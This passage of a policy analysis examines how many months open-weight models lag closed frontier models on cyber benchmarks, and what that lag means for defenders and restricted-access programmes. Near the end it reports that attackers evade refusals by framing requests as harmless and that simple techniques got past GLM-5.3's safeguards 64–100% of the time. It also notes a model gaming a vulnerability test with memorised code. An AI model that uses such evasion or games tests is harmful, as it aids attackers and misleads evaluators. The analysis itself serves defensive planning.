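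The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The other Chinese model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier, so DeepSeek's delay there was longer than the headline range. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

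AISI compares release dates, whereas Epoch's average includes the wait for the next open-weight model. If an open-weight model matches a closed model released four months earlier, and the next open-weight model comes out three months later, the delay grows from four months to seven in between. Published figures therefore differ partly because of when the delay was measured.

In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that Moonshot's new model was significantly less capable than the latest closed models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but couldn't complete the hardest levels of ExploitBench. That benchmark uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine to test how far a model gets towards a working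 exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a month later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits without help. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, in April. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance, so on this one test Anthropic's lead lasted less than five months. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an outside comparison is useful.

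Epoch has made one with a cybersecurity version of its index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give these scores in *The Epoch Brief*, and some of them come from only a few tests.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | Closed | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Closed | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Closed | 165 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Open | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Closed | 171 |
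| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Closed | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between the closed models released in March and April, and below Mythos Preview. Epoch describes this as a delay of six to seven months, counting back from October. The delay is four to six months if counted from GLM-5.3's release in late August.

Open models may lag further behind closed ones than public benchmarks suggest. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. It also notes that closed developers sometimes keep their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that can degrade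 them.

Memorisation is another reason for caution. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that, in one test of finding flaws, code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the security firm Irregular examined. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so it's unclear how much this distorts the comparison. In Irregular's simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios. The firm had first seen that level of progress in closed models about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

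*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, which count the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. In December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A developer using all these measurements to plan would have to assume a lead somewhere between three and eight months.

### Models already in products

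A closed developer keeps its lead by releasing better models, but the models already in its customers' products don't change. Suppose a firm builds an assistant on the best closed model on the day it comes out and keeps it for a year. If open-weight models take four months to catch up, attackers can download an equal or better model for eight of those twelve months, or for five if catching up takes seven months. A firm that starts with a six-month-old model may never have a lead.

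A closed developer's lead may not protect a firm that chooses a small model for its price. In Epoch's general index, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 143.1 when Anthropic released it in October 2025. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, which scored 145.8, had been available since July. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 148.7, led for about three weeks in 2026 until GLM-5.1 scored 149.9. These scores are too uncertain to show which model in each pair is better, but a firm using one of the smaller closed models shouldn't assume that attackers have a weaker one.

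Even when attackers' models catch up in general ability, some targets are harder to attack than others, as the early Llama models showed. Epoch's index also measures ability differently from the exam behind the gap formula, so nobody can convert a delay in months directly into an attack success rate. A firm has to test its own product to learn how often attacks on it succeed.

Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems when stronger open-weight models come out, because passing a test in January shows only that a system resists the attackers available then. The new model has to search for new attacks in each retest, since reusing old ones gave Google DeepMind a misleadingly good result for Gemini. Z.ai and Moonshot alone released about seven open-weight models between January and August 2026, so a firm that followed the advice strictly would test roughly once a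 month.

The testing may be affordable, since a full AutoRISE search cost $116. Acting on a bad result is harder, because the firm may need to add a classifier or switch to a newer model, and then check that the rest of its product still works.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also use its lead to give defenders its strongest cyber abilities first. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety framework. It limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

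*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a permanent approach, in which OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. An open-weight developer can restrict access only until it releases the weights, after which anyone can have the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested its safety controls and let selected security partners use the model.

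AISI calls the delay between closed and open-weight models "preparation time", which is valuable only if defenders use it. The best evidence that they can use it comes from Project Glasswing, a restricted programme through which Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is Anthropic's own count, and it covers all vulnerabilities found, whether or not they have been fixed.

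Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, so April's total was roughly 14 times its earlier monthly rate. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and big improvements in the company's methods for directing them and filtering their output, so access alone would probably have achieved less.

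Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders now have a chance to win decisively. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders could win this way if Firefox has a limited number of holes and Mozilla finds nearly all of them. But we can't tell from 423 fixes in a month how many holes remain. Mozilla also warns other teams that they may have to put this work ahead of everything else, which not every organisation can do.

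### Who gets left out

Restricted access to a model also helps people who don't have access. Everyone who uses Firefox, for example, gets the repairs made with help from Mythos Preview. But a small firm with its own software gets nothing comparable unless someone lets it use the model or checks the software for it.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that restriction kept the most advanced model from cyber defenders just as attackers got open-weight models nearly as good. On this view, a small defender has to wait for a downloadable model, which attackers get on the same day. The objection is strong for organisations outside the restricted-access programme, but weaker as an argument against having the programme at all. Opening Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have given attackers the same ability about five months sooner, unless its safeguards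 had held.

Downloadable models do give the excluded defenders some help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The article also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

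The hospital faces a further problem once open-weight models catch up, because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built working exploits for 8 of them. By October, a downloadable model could do similar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

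The many repairs made during a head start protect those who install them quickly and may endanger those who don't. A fair way to judge a restricted release would be to count how many affected machines had the updates when the first comparable open-weight model appeared. The figures of 10,000 vulnerabilities and 423 Firefox fixes don't measure how many machines had been updated by then.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further than Saxe and doubts that anyone can still reserve these abilities for benign users. That looks overstated for the newest models. In October, GLM-5.3 was still 11 points behind OpenAI's Astra on Epoch's cyber index, so OpenAI was withholding abilities that attackers couldn't download. The argument is much stronger for abilities at the level of early 2026, which are already public.

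### Attackers don't have to wait

Attackers can use at least the best open-weight model. They may also be able to use closed models, because some are easy to jailbreak and experts have got past even strong safeguards within hours. Attackers can also avoid jailbreaks by asking for things that look harmless, such as help understanding a piece of code. The espionage campaign described earlier worked this way.

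There have been other cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of Anthropic's investigations into attackers who used AI in real operations. The delay before open-weight models catch up may not matter to such attackers. The delay still restrains attackers whom a closed provider has banned and those who need an ability that the provider successfully blocks.

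Even then, the lead protects only against attacks that need the newest ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 experiment by the security firm A Security, which planted flaws in purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, and none of the five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did better. DeepSeek also cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, against $9.54 for the cheapest closed model, though these figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan. A Security has a product to sell, and its test didn't include Anthropic's models. Still, someone attacking an ordinary website may gain very little from the ability to break a modern browser.

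The delays come from measurements of models, but what attackers will do with those models is mostly inference. Saxe makes a plausible forecast that an underground market will sell access to powerful open-weight models, as markets already do for malware and stolen passwords. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well there might fail against a well-run company.

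Attackers also differ in what they can run. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year, so someone with only a home computer may be further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model is. A group that can rent servers doesn't have that extra delay. Refusals will hardly slow it down either, since Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.
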